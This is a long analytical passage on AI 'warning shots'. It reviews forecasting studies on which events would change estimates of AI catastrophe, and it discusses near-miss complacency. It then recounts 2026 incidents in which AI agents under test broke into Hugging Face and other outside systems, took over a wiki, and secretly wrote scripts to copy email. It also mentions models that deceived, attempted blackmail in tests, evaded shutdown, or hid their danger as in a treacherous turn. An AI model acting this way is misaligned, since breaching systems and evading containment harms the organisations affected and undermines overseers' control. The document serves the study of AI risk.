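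The twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they don't represent experts or forecasters in general. Their conditional forecasts are also hard to interpret. When asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture it defying governments, while a sceptic may picture a technicality in a laboratory. Most participants seem to have considered everything an event would reveal about the world, so their answers don't show whether the event itself would make catastrophe more or less likely. The researchers also didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising events happened together.

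### Questions from expert interviews

The people in the 2023 study had to find their own questions. McCaslin and colleagues searched more systematically, interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described the events, each at least 10 percent likely, that would most change that estimate. They could earn $1,000 for the best questions. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

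Eight sceptical superforecasters, who had all taken part in the 2023 study, made one-minute forecasts on the 75 questions. The researchers used these forecasts and other ratings to choose a smaller set for longer forecasts. The superforecasters then rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The table shows the five highest scores and the top-scoring question from the websites.

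| Event | Deadline | Average percent of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and experts think the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% |
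| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Experts think a pathogen that could threaten extinction is possible and affordable | 2030 | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | 2027 | 0.28% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were about nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be chance (p = 0.10). People choose the popular questions because they find them interesting, not for what they reveal about extinction, so the comparison isn't a criticism of the websites.

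The order within the table is much less reliable. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5 percent chance that AI systems would shut people out of things such as their money and elections, but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. For that person, the question was worth 25 percent of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5 percent, which would rank the question below four others in the table. The top question also ranks first because of a single strong opinion. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The advantage of interviews is more reliable, because without that one extreme answer, the interview questions due by 2030 would still score about six times as high as the popular ones.

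Harm made up only 7 percent of the topics in a larger set of 265 website questions, compared with 20 percent in the interview questions. Faster progress or more investment, which the researchers call "acceleration", made up 48 percent of the website topics and 36 percent of the interview topics. (Some questions had more than one topic.) If the superforecasters' ratings are roughly right, the websites have many questions about progress and few about the harms these forecasters would find most informative. But the third-highest question in the table is about revenue, a sign of acceleration, so the ratings don't show that only harms are worth watching.

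Experts rated the questions differently, giving their highest score, 14.7 percent, to whether the world would still have no aligned AGI in 2070. Their scores averaged 0.63 percent for questions due by 2030 and 5.9 percent for later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, replying to a reader on the EA Forum, warned against reading too much into the expert score for any one question, because only four to six experts had answered each. The experts also did not rate the top question in the table.

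The experts' preference for later questions is partly inevitable, because questions closer to the endpoint are usually more informative. A question about whether humanity will be alive in 2099 would get nearly the maximum score but be useless as a warning. A good early sign has to leave time to act, and the percent of maximum does not account for that time.

Several events together can be much more informative than one. The researchers asked seven superforecasters to consider every combination of outcomes for four of the high-scoring questions in the table, leaving out the one about revenue. The group's average estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. Forecasters could therefore learn a good deal from a decade of events even though individual questions have low scores.

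These numbers are unstable, however. The superforecasters' average forecast of extinction was 0.25 percent in the main survey and 0.94 percent in the survey of combinations some months later. Two people had raised theirs about fourfold, perhaps because of events in between or because the exercise had made them think. Many participants also struggled with conditional forecasts at first, and gave answers implying that extinction and an earlier event together were more likely than extinction overall.

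### Harm or capability

The most recent evidence comes from a much broader survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which collected forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about a major harm event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. The public gave 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. They thought the most likely causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

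Experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a future where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a future where it equals or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
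| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt.

These forecasts make capability look more informative than it did in the earlier studies. Suppose, for simplicity, that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities and are equally likely. An expert with the median forecasts would then put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent. Learning which kind of progress occurred would move her to 2 or 10 percent, for a score of about 7 percent of the maximum. If she gave rapid progress only a 20 percent chance, the score would be about 7.5 percent. Both scores are higher than any in the superforecasters' table.

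The survey doesn't report how a major harm event would change the forecast of catastrophe, but the change would be limited because the event already has a 62 percent chance of happening. It could raise the same expert's forecast from 6 percent to at most 9.7 percent, and only if catastrophe were impossible without it. If catastrophe were twice as likely with the event as without it, learning whether the event happened would provide only about 1.3 percent of the maximum possible information about catastrophe. For the event to be as informative as the pace of progress, catastrophe would have to be about seven times as likely with it as without it.

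The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they ask about very different harms and capabilities. For the superforecasters, the most informative harm was the death of a million people followed by a poor response. Fifty deaths would be less surprising, because most experts already expect something of the kind. Similarly, writing popular apps is a single skill, while in the rapid scenario AI matches the best people at almost everything. An event is informative to the extent that it is surprising and more likely in worlds where AI is dangerous, so whether it is a harm or a capability is a poor guide to whether it is worth watching. Most recorded AI incidents are far milder than any harm in these studies, so they should change forecasts even less.

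The numbers aren't directly comparable. McCaslin and colleagues asked about a world with fewer than 5,000 people left, while the catastrophe in the 2026 survey could leave nearly 90 percent of humanity alive. Asking about a less severe outcome can raise forecasts considerably. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of people before 2100, the median sceptic gave 1 percent, about ten times the forecast for an existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant gave 32 percent. The 2026 panel also wasn't divided into groups chosen for extreme views. Finally, the worlds experts imagined in the survey's two scenarios may differ in many ways besides the pace of AI, so the fivefold difference can't all be attributed to capability.

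### Questions that have resolved

The questions in the 2023 study have deadlines in 2030 or later, and the earliest deadline among those that received longer forecasts in the 2024 study is in 2027, so none had reached its deadline by October 2026. Many could already have resolved yes, but they can resolve no only at their deadlines, and most of the narrowing between sceptical and concerned forecasters was expected to come from questions resolving no.

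One question asks whether a leading laboratory's AI will behave deceptively by 2030. It can resolve yes if the laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems did so. This may already have happened, since a report of deception in a laboratory test, such as those in which models tried blackmail, could be enough. The superforecasters gave a yes a 32 percent chance on average and said it would roughly triple their forecast of extinction. They probably had something more serious in mind than a contrived test.

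In the 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count because the models were already public. The order is still evidence about whether governments will act, even though it didn't change the question's official answer.

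The 2023 study provides some evidence of how people react to real events, because it took place just after GPT-4 came out, when politicians and the public were starting to notice AI. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the two-month study, and three of them attributed this to the policy response. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. The group's median fell by five points, more than twice the fall it expected if evaluators found no dangerous abilities by 2030. The news did not cause the whole drop, but the result suggests that scores for individual questions understate how much people will change their minds as events accumulate.

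McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same participants again once the 2030 questions are settled. That would show whether they change their forecasts by as much as they said they would, or find reasons why the event didn't count.

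## Whether an incident raises or lowers the later risk

The forecast probability of catastrophe can rise after an incident even if the incident has made the world safer, as in the earlier example of fragile and sturdy worlds. Whether the incident itself makes a later catastrophe more or less likely depends on three effects, which can occur together.

### Three effects of one incident

An incident can have an evidential effect, meaning that it reveals danger that already existed. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, it was probably capable of doing so the day before, and only people's knowledge has changed.

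An incident can also raise the later risk. An attack that shuts down a power grid leaves a society less able to cope with the next shock, as in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. The victims may retaliate against a country they blame. Other governments may decide they need the same weapon and neglect safety in the race to build it. If most incidents do little damage, people may get used to them.

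Retaliation could raise the later risk a great deal by making war more likely. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 40 percent if two major powers were at war for at least a year by 2030, and at 19 percent if not. The group's median estimate for the chance of such a war was 11.5 percent. If war itself caused the whole difference, an incident that raised the chance of war from 11.5 to 50 percent would add about 8 percentage points to the risk.

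Finally, an incident can lower the later risk by prompting repairs, regulation or more caution, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. For AI, the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 18 percent if the United States adopted at least five of twelve policies that Muehlhauser had proposed, and 28 percent if it didn't. Their median estimate of the chance of adoption was 36 percent. On the same simple assumption, an incident that made adoption certain would lower the risk from about 24 to 18 percent, a slightly smaller change than the increase from the war.

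These forecasts can't fully separate an event's effect on the risk from what the event reveals about it. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that new regulations might reduce the risk and yet be a bad sign, if governments passed them only because AI had become alarming. That possibility made little visible difference here. All eleven concerned participants and six of the eleven sceptics would be less worried if the policies passed, and the other five sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts.

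### How strong a response has to be

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI is dangerous by default, meaning it has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe unless people do more to prevent one. If AI isn't dangerous, there will be no catastrophe. The chance of a serious incident is 50 percent if AI is dangerous and 10 percent if it isn't. Before anyone knows whether an incident will happen, the risk of catastrophe without further prevention is 30 percent of 40 percent, or 12 percent.

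The chance that AI is dangerous and an incident happens is 15 percent, and the chance that AI is safe and an incident happens is 7 percent. After an incident, the probability that AI is dangerous is therefore 15/22, or 68 percent, and the risk of catastrophe is 27 percent. If no incident happens, the probability that AI is dangerous is 15/78, or 19 percent, and the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent.

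Now suppose that people respond to the incident and halve the danger. The risk falls from 27 to 14 percent, so the incident has helped. It is still bad news, because 14 percent is higher than the 8 percent that people would face if there had been no incident. The incident is good news only if the response brings the risk below 8 percent, which means cutting the danger by about 72 percent:

Cut needed = 1 − (risk without an incident ÷ risk after an incident with no response) = 1 − 7.7/27.3 = 0.72

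An incident that also does lasting harm requires an even stronger response. If reforms halve the danger but the damage to society raises it by 30 percent, the danger is 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 times what it was, and the risk is about 18 percent. The incident has still reduced the danger on balance, though a forecaster would be considerably more worried than if it had never happened.

A forecast can therefore rise after an incident whether the incident helped, hurt or made no difference. A fall is more informative because, in this example, a forecaster who says an incident would lower her forecast must expect a response that removes nearly three quarters of the danger.

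The response doesn't have to cut the danger as much when the incident is weaker evidence. If safe AI also had a 40 percent chance of causing an incident, people would learn little from one, and a response that cut the danger by 25 percent would be enough to lower the later risk. Routine failures can therefore lower the risk if they prompt even modest repairs, while an incident that would hardly ever happen with safe AI lowers it only if the response is very strong.

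The cut also depends on the forecaster's initial probability that AI is dangerous. The table varies only that probability and keeps the original chances of an incident, 50 and 10 percent.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Initial risk | Risk after an incident, with no response | Risk without an incident | Cut needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 88% |
| 30% | 12% | 27% | 8% | 72% |
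| 60% | 24% | 35% | 18% | 48% |
| 90% | 36% | 39% | 33% | 15% |

Someone in the bottom row already expects AI to be dangerous, so an incident mostly confirms what she thought, and even a weak response lowers her forecast of the later risk. Someone in the top row would still think AI was probably safe after an incident, but her estimate of the risk would rise nearly fivefold, and almost no realistic response would offset that increase. Two people can therefore agree on how society would respond and still move their forecasts in opposite directions.

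A response can also lower a forecast because it is better than expected. Someone who had expected no response would start at 12 percent, and her forecast would fall below that if the response cut the danger by more than 56 percent. Part of that drop would come from what she learned about society rather than about the incident. One concerned participant in the 2023 study, who went from 25 to 20 percent, seems to have had a similar reason, writing that the reaction to AI risk in recent months had exceeded "fairly high" expectations.

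### What forecasters expected from a disaster

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about several kinds of harm that AI might cause by 2030. One question concerned "escalating warning shots", a pair of disasters in which the second is worse than the first. They asked it twice, first for a forecast that took about ten minutes and later for one that took about an hour.

The basic wording was the same both times. AI must cause an event that kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage within three days. Within three years of that event, it must cause another that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage. Two expensive accidents that killed nobody could therefore count.

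The longer version clarified that the disasters had to come from AI acting autonomously or be impossible without major advances in AI. Drone attacks like those in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without the technology. A terrorist attack would count if it used a much deadlier bioweapon that AI had helped to build. Stock market losses would not count as damage.

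The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't. The last column shows how many concerned participants would become more or less worried if the event happened. For the cyberattack event to count, AI had to play a part in at least half of the ten costliest attacks before 2030, and a security breach had to kill or injure at least 100 people.

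| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if it happens / if not | Sceptical: if it happens / if not | Concerned: more / less worried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious cyberattacks | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 2 / 3 |
| One disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 7 / 1 |
| Escalating warning shots, ten-minute version | 37% / 23% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 6 / 2 |
| Escalating warning shots, longer version | 17% / 23% | 1.30% / 0.10% | 3 / 4 |

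The concerned group's answers changed direction between the two versions of the question. In the ten-minute version, most of its members thought escalating disasters would be a very bad sign. In the longer version, the group's median forecast of the later risk was lower with the disasters than without them. The disasters raised the sceptics' forecasts in both versions, and by much more in the longer one.

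One explanation is that people think first of the danger a disaster would reveal, and only later of how governments would react. The clarifications may also have mattered, because they ruled out a mere fall in share prices. The remaining events were more serious, which could mean both stronger evidence of danger and a stronger reaction. But the study can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the new wording. The respondents may also have differed, since eight concerned participants answered the short version and seven answered the long one.

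The reversal is also much weaker than the medians suggest. In the longer version, four concerned participants would be less worried and three would be more worried, so one different answer would have reversed the majority. Their forecasts after such disasters ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the change between versions as a reason to doubt that conditional forecasts like these are robust. The forecasts do show that people who know the subject well disagree about whether such disasters would raise or lower the later risk, and not only about how much.

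Both groups also thought escalating disasters by 2030 were unlikely. In the longer version, the median concerned participant gave them a 5 percent chance and the median sceptic 0.25 percent. If we treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts, such a pair of disasters would precede only about 4 percent of the catastrophes the concerned group feared and about 3 percent of those the sceptics considered possible. These shares are low partly because disasters after 2030 don't count. Even so, reaching 2030 without such disasters would reassure both groups very little.

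### Why the two groups moved differently

The sceptics' answers seem odd at first because sceptics had more faith in society's response. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the adequacy of that response among the groups' main disagreements. One sceptic, whom the study calls James, compared humanity to an immune system. He expected people to respond if an AI did something bad, so a bad event alone was not enough to make him raise his forecast. Other sceptics expected governments to clamp down, and developers and hackers to test any important system severely.

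However, the escalating question describes a world in which society's protective response has failed at least once. People have up to three years to respond after the first disaster, and an event at least ten times as large by one of the two measures may still follow. The disasters would then be evidence that the response they were expected to prompt does not work well. As Rosenberg and colleagues interpret it, a sceptic would have been wrong about both how dangerous AI is and how well people control it.

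The sceptics also expected little benefit from a response. With an enforced international pause of at least six months in AI research, the median sceptic's forecast would be 0.09 percent instead of 0.10. This reduction is much smaller than the 88 percent cut in the top row of the earlier table. On these numbers, it makes sense for a sceptic to become more worried after an incident, however sensibly governments react.

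The median concerned participant thought a pause would reduce the risk far more than Muehlhauser's policies would, putting the risk at 9 percent with a pause and 22 percent without one. If a disaster guaranteed a pause, and the pause caused all of that difference, the danger would fall by about 57 percent. Making Muehlhauser's policies certain would reduce it by about 26 percent. For someone with an initial risk estimate of 24 percent, close to the concerned group's median, an incident lowers the estimate only if the response cuts the danger by more than 48 percent. Only the pause would cut it by that much, so it isn't surprising that the concerned group split almost evenly.

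The concerned participants expected a weaker response because regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and because they thought global efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change had not been effective enough. One of them, Riley, also argued that a company may accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in return for a much larger chance of becoming rich, since it would keep the profit while everyone shared the risk. A disaster doesn't remove that incentive, and might strengthen it if it shows how powerful the technology has become.

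Participants explained their thinking in more detail for a scenario in which nobody has been harmed but evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Nine of the eleven sceptics would be more worried, and the other two wouldn't change their forecasts. Kim, a sceptic, would raise a forecast of 0.02 percent to 5 percent, because a single mistake might release an AI that spread like a virus and that nobody could find. Among the concerned participants, eight would be more worried and three would be less worried.

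Riley thought the finding would make a good policy response more likely but also mean powerful AI was closer, and concluded, "I don't know how it all washes out." Zoe would be a little less worried, because the finding would show that evaluators could detect dangerous abilities by 2030.

The largest change came from Ume, a concerned participant whose forecast would fall from 60 to 3 percent. Ume doubted that anyone would test such abilities in an open environment, and thought that a misaligned AI would have to be clever enough to evade shutdown but foolish enough to reveal that it could. If evaluators found these abilities, Ume thought the most likely explanation would be that the AI was aligned and was showing them honestly. The forecast would fall because the finding would be more probable in a safe world than in a dangerous one, giving it a likelihood ratio below 1, and not because of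 regulation or repair.

Ume's answer means that a falling forecast implies a strong response only when the incident is evidence of danger. A forecaster who lowers her estimate after an incident may expect governments to act, or she may think that a really dangerous AI would have avoided attracting attention. Readers can't tell which from her estimate alone.

### A dispute about the later study

The same problem came up in a later Forecasting Research Institute study. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts about an "administrative disempowerment warning shot", in which AI systems take away ordinary rights and services on a large scale. On average, the experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this happened by 2030 as if it didn't.

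A reader, Will Aldred, was surprised. He accepted that a warning shot would suggest AI was more dangerous, but thought it could also persuade politicians, AI companies and the public to take the risk seriously. He found it far from obvious which effect would be larger, and asked whether the experts expected the reaction to be small or had not considered it.

Avital Morris, who co-wrote the study, gave three possible reasons for the result. Only four to six experts had answered each question. The event was also an unusual warning shot. It might not provoke the reaction that deaths or damage would, or it might be especially hard to recover from. Finally, the concerned group in the 2023 study would have become less worried after escalating disasters, mostly for the reasons Aldred gave, and that group overlapped substantially with these experts.

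The way the researchers combined the answers strengthens her point about sample size. They calculated how many times higher or lower each expert's risk estimate would be if the event happened, averaged these ratios, and multiplied the whole group's average risk of 17 percent by the result. If four experts expected no change and a fifth expected a sevenfold increase, the average would be a 2.2-fold increase. The published result could therefore come from a real difference of opinion about warning shots or from one expert who expected a very large increase.

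The wording supports her second point. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the event could be AI systems freezing assets for over a year, affecting at least 1 percent of a country's people. It could also be AI systems cutting off internet access for more than 10 percent of people for at least three months, or keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Because the asset freeze and the internet cutoff must last so long, they include a failure to repair the damage quickly, much as the escalating disasters include a failure to prevent the second one.

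The third point is the weakest. The concerned group would have become less worried only in the longer version of the 2023 question, and by a margin of one person. In the ten-minute version, and after a single disaster, most members would have become more worried. The earlier study therefore doesn't show that experts generally expect lethal warning shots to reduce the risk, and the two studies may not conflict.

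Aldred also said that the most dangerous AIs would probably be good at not giving any warning, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. This changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose AI still has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, made up of a 15 percent chance of a clumsy dangerous AI and a 15 percent chance of a cunning one. The clumsy AI has a 90 percent chance of causing an incident and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while for the cunning AI these chances are 10 percent and 60 percent.

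The averages for dangerous AI are still 50 and 40 percent, and the initial risk is still 12 percent, but the risk is now only 16 percent after an incident and 11 percent without one. An incident suggests that AI is dangerous but also that it is probably the clumsy kind. The absence of incidents is less reassuring because a cunning AI would not cause any either. A response that cuts the danger by 34 percent is now enough to make the risk lower than it would be without an incident, compared with 72 percent before. But the response would also have to work against cunning AI. Reforms that only fixed the clumsy AI's mistakes could prevent most incidents without reducing the larger danger.

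### Near misses and complacency

These forecasts all concern dramatic events, but most AI incidents do little harm. Research on other technologies suggests that harmless failures can make people less careful.

The best-known case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but from the second flight onwards engineers sometimes found that hot gas had eroded them. The shuttle came home each time, and engineers who analysed the damage decided that the joint still had a margin of safety. They came to accept a fault they had once considered unacceptable. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, a joint failed after an unusually cold night and all seven astronauts died.

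Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She did not think the engineers and managers were reckless, because they mostly followed NASA's own procedures and each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one. But they mistakenly treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss showed only that the chance of losing a shuttle was probably below about 12 percent per flight.

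Experiments have found the same tendency in individuals. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. People judged the lucky manager much more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In a separate exercise, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk with a Mars rover, because seeing the danger pass without harm had made it feel smaller.

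Complacency of this kind can cause an informative incident to raise the later risk. A near miss may be nearly as good evidence of danger as an accident, because the two often differ only by luck. But a near miss leaves fewer victims and provokes less public anger, so it creates less pressure for reform, and the people who run the system may relax. In the worked example, if operators respond to a near miss by dropping checks and the danger rises by a fifth, the risk increases from 27 to about 33 percent.

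A successful response can also lead to complacency. James described a "warning paradox" in which his own forecast was low partly because other people's were high, since worried researchers would work to make AI safer. If they succeeded and incidents became rare, the worry that motivated their work might fade.

How people describe a near miss affects what they do next. In later experiments about natural disasters, Dillon and Tinsley, with Matthew Cronin, found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more when they saw it as one that almost did. When a human reviewer stops an AI agent from deleting a hospital's records, the company can truthfully report either that its safeguards worked or that two automatic monitors missed the action and only one tired reviewer was left to stop it. The second report is much more likely to get the monitors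 fixed.

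## How institutions responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone telling them to. They took little data and hurt nobody, so for society as a whole the breach was closer to a near miss than a disaster. Other AI companies soon disclosed breaches of their own. How institutions reacted over the next five months is the best evidence so far on whether they act on warnings from AI incidents.

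### What people expected

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI. After it had killed tens of millions of people, he thought, banning research that makes viruses more dangerous should have been fairly easy, since only a few scientists wanted to do it, whereas a huge industry wants to build AI quickly. But governments had not agreed on a ban, and public money still paid for some of the research. Soares concluded that anyone who expects governments to behave sensibly after an AI accident has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence by then.

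Readers replied that the pandemic was only one example, and that governments had acted firmly after the September 2001 attacks and had dealt with the Y2K bug. One reader pointed out that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law. Another thought a warning might lead the AI companies to slow down even if no law changed, which could gain a couple of years.

The forecaster Eli Lifland roughly estimated how likely warning shots were to save a world otherwise heading for disaster. He gave a 75 percent chance that at least one would happen, a 50 percent chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan for reacting, a 35 percent chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and a 5 percent chance that carrying it out would prevent the disaster. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.66 percent. Lifland doubted the last step most, and even if the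 other three were certain, the estimate would be only 5 percent.

Some people who worry about AI doubt that an event can persuade anyone by itself. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so people have to infer that it was a warning. Someone who already fears AI sees a narrow escape, while others see a fixable bug. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny.

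One contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong discussion, was more hopeful. They thought it would be enough of a warning to catch a capable model subverting security measures in a way that only a misaligned model's attempt to escape could explain.

Researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI have proposed eight conditions for an effective warning shot. It must happen, and happen early enough for people to respond. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development, and advocates must have a suitable policy ready. The researchers thought it quite plausible that no event would ever meet all eight conditions.

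### What happened, and when the public learned of it

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack with reduced safeguards. The agents apparently inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. They were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board.

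Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during tests. *‘Significant loss of control’*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that one model read a user's personal information and another downloaded a real business's user data and deleted records. A third got into unrelated accounts before it stopped, and the fourth published a harmful software package that real systems then installed.

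Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, also includes Meta and counts five known cases across the three companies in July and August. The "10" in the title may come from a British study in which agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 test runs, which is not the same as breaching ten organisations.

The public usually learned of these events late.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned |
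| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents first show the behaviour behind the July breach | May | 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's part in it on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | By 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but never runs them | A few weeks before disclosure | 18 November |

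The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), and the May date from CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's August account.

Hugging Face, the victim, made the fastest disclosure. It announced the breach on 16 July but, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and disclosed two days later that one of its models was responsible.

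Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The day after they published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The table makes disclosure look faster than it was because it can include only disclosed incidents. By mid-November OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control, but California alleges that the company admitted more than 80 to investigators. If so, about two thirds were still undisclosed, and the delays in disclosing them were still growing. Not all of these were successful attacks, and the total depends heavily on what is counted. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens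 of thousands of security incidents.

The rate of reported incidents rose much less than the attention they received. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported losses of control a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. So institutions that began to act in July were probably reacting to one vivid case rather than to a sudden rise in incidents.

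### What the companies changed

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world" in its August account. It promised more isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control over model weights and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. It had missed earlier chances to act, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs before the breach that OpenAI's models were getting out of their test environments.

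OpenAI also suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In late September it paused training on its most capable models, the second such pause since July according to *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

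These decisions are better evidence of a change in behaviour than the promises, because a company that stops training or drops a product loses time and money. But OpenAI could reverse any of them at any time.

The episode of 20 September suggests that the new safeguards made detection much faster, but containment failed again even though OpenAI had strengthened it. Before the July breach, the agents had been acting outside their test since at least 9 July, and OpenAI noticed on 19 July. In September, California alleges, OpenAI detected the problem within minutes, but nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

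On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents. The company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The November disclosure about email fits that promise, since the agent had never run the scripts and had done no harm.

Company leaders also asked for rules. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would support state laws until Congress acted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the July breach in a September essay calling for a slower pace of development. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.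 Current and former OpenAI employees warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

### The White House and Congress

President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach before the breach. His executive order of 2 June asked agencies to set up a system through which developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access to their strongest models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

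The approach did not change afterwards. In September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". He had the power to do more. A month before the breach, his government had suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

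The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. Reuters reported the agency's confirmation on 30 September in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July breach, which suggests that the disclosure did not prompt it.

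Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI identified itself. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a very powerful AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would not have applied to the July breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

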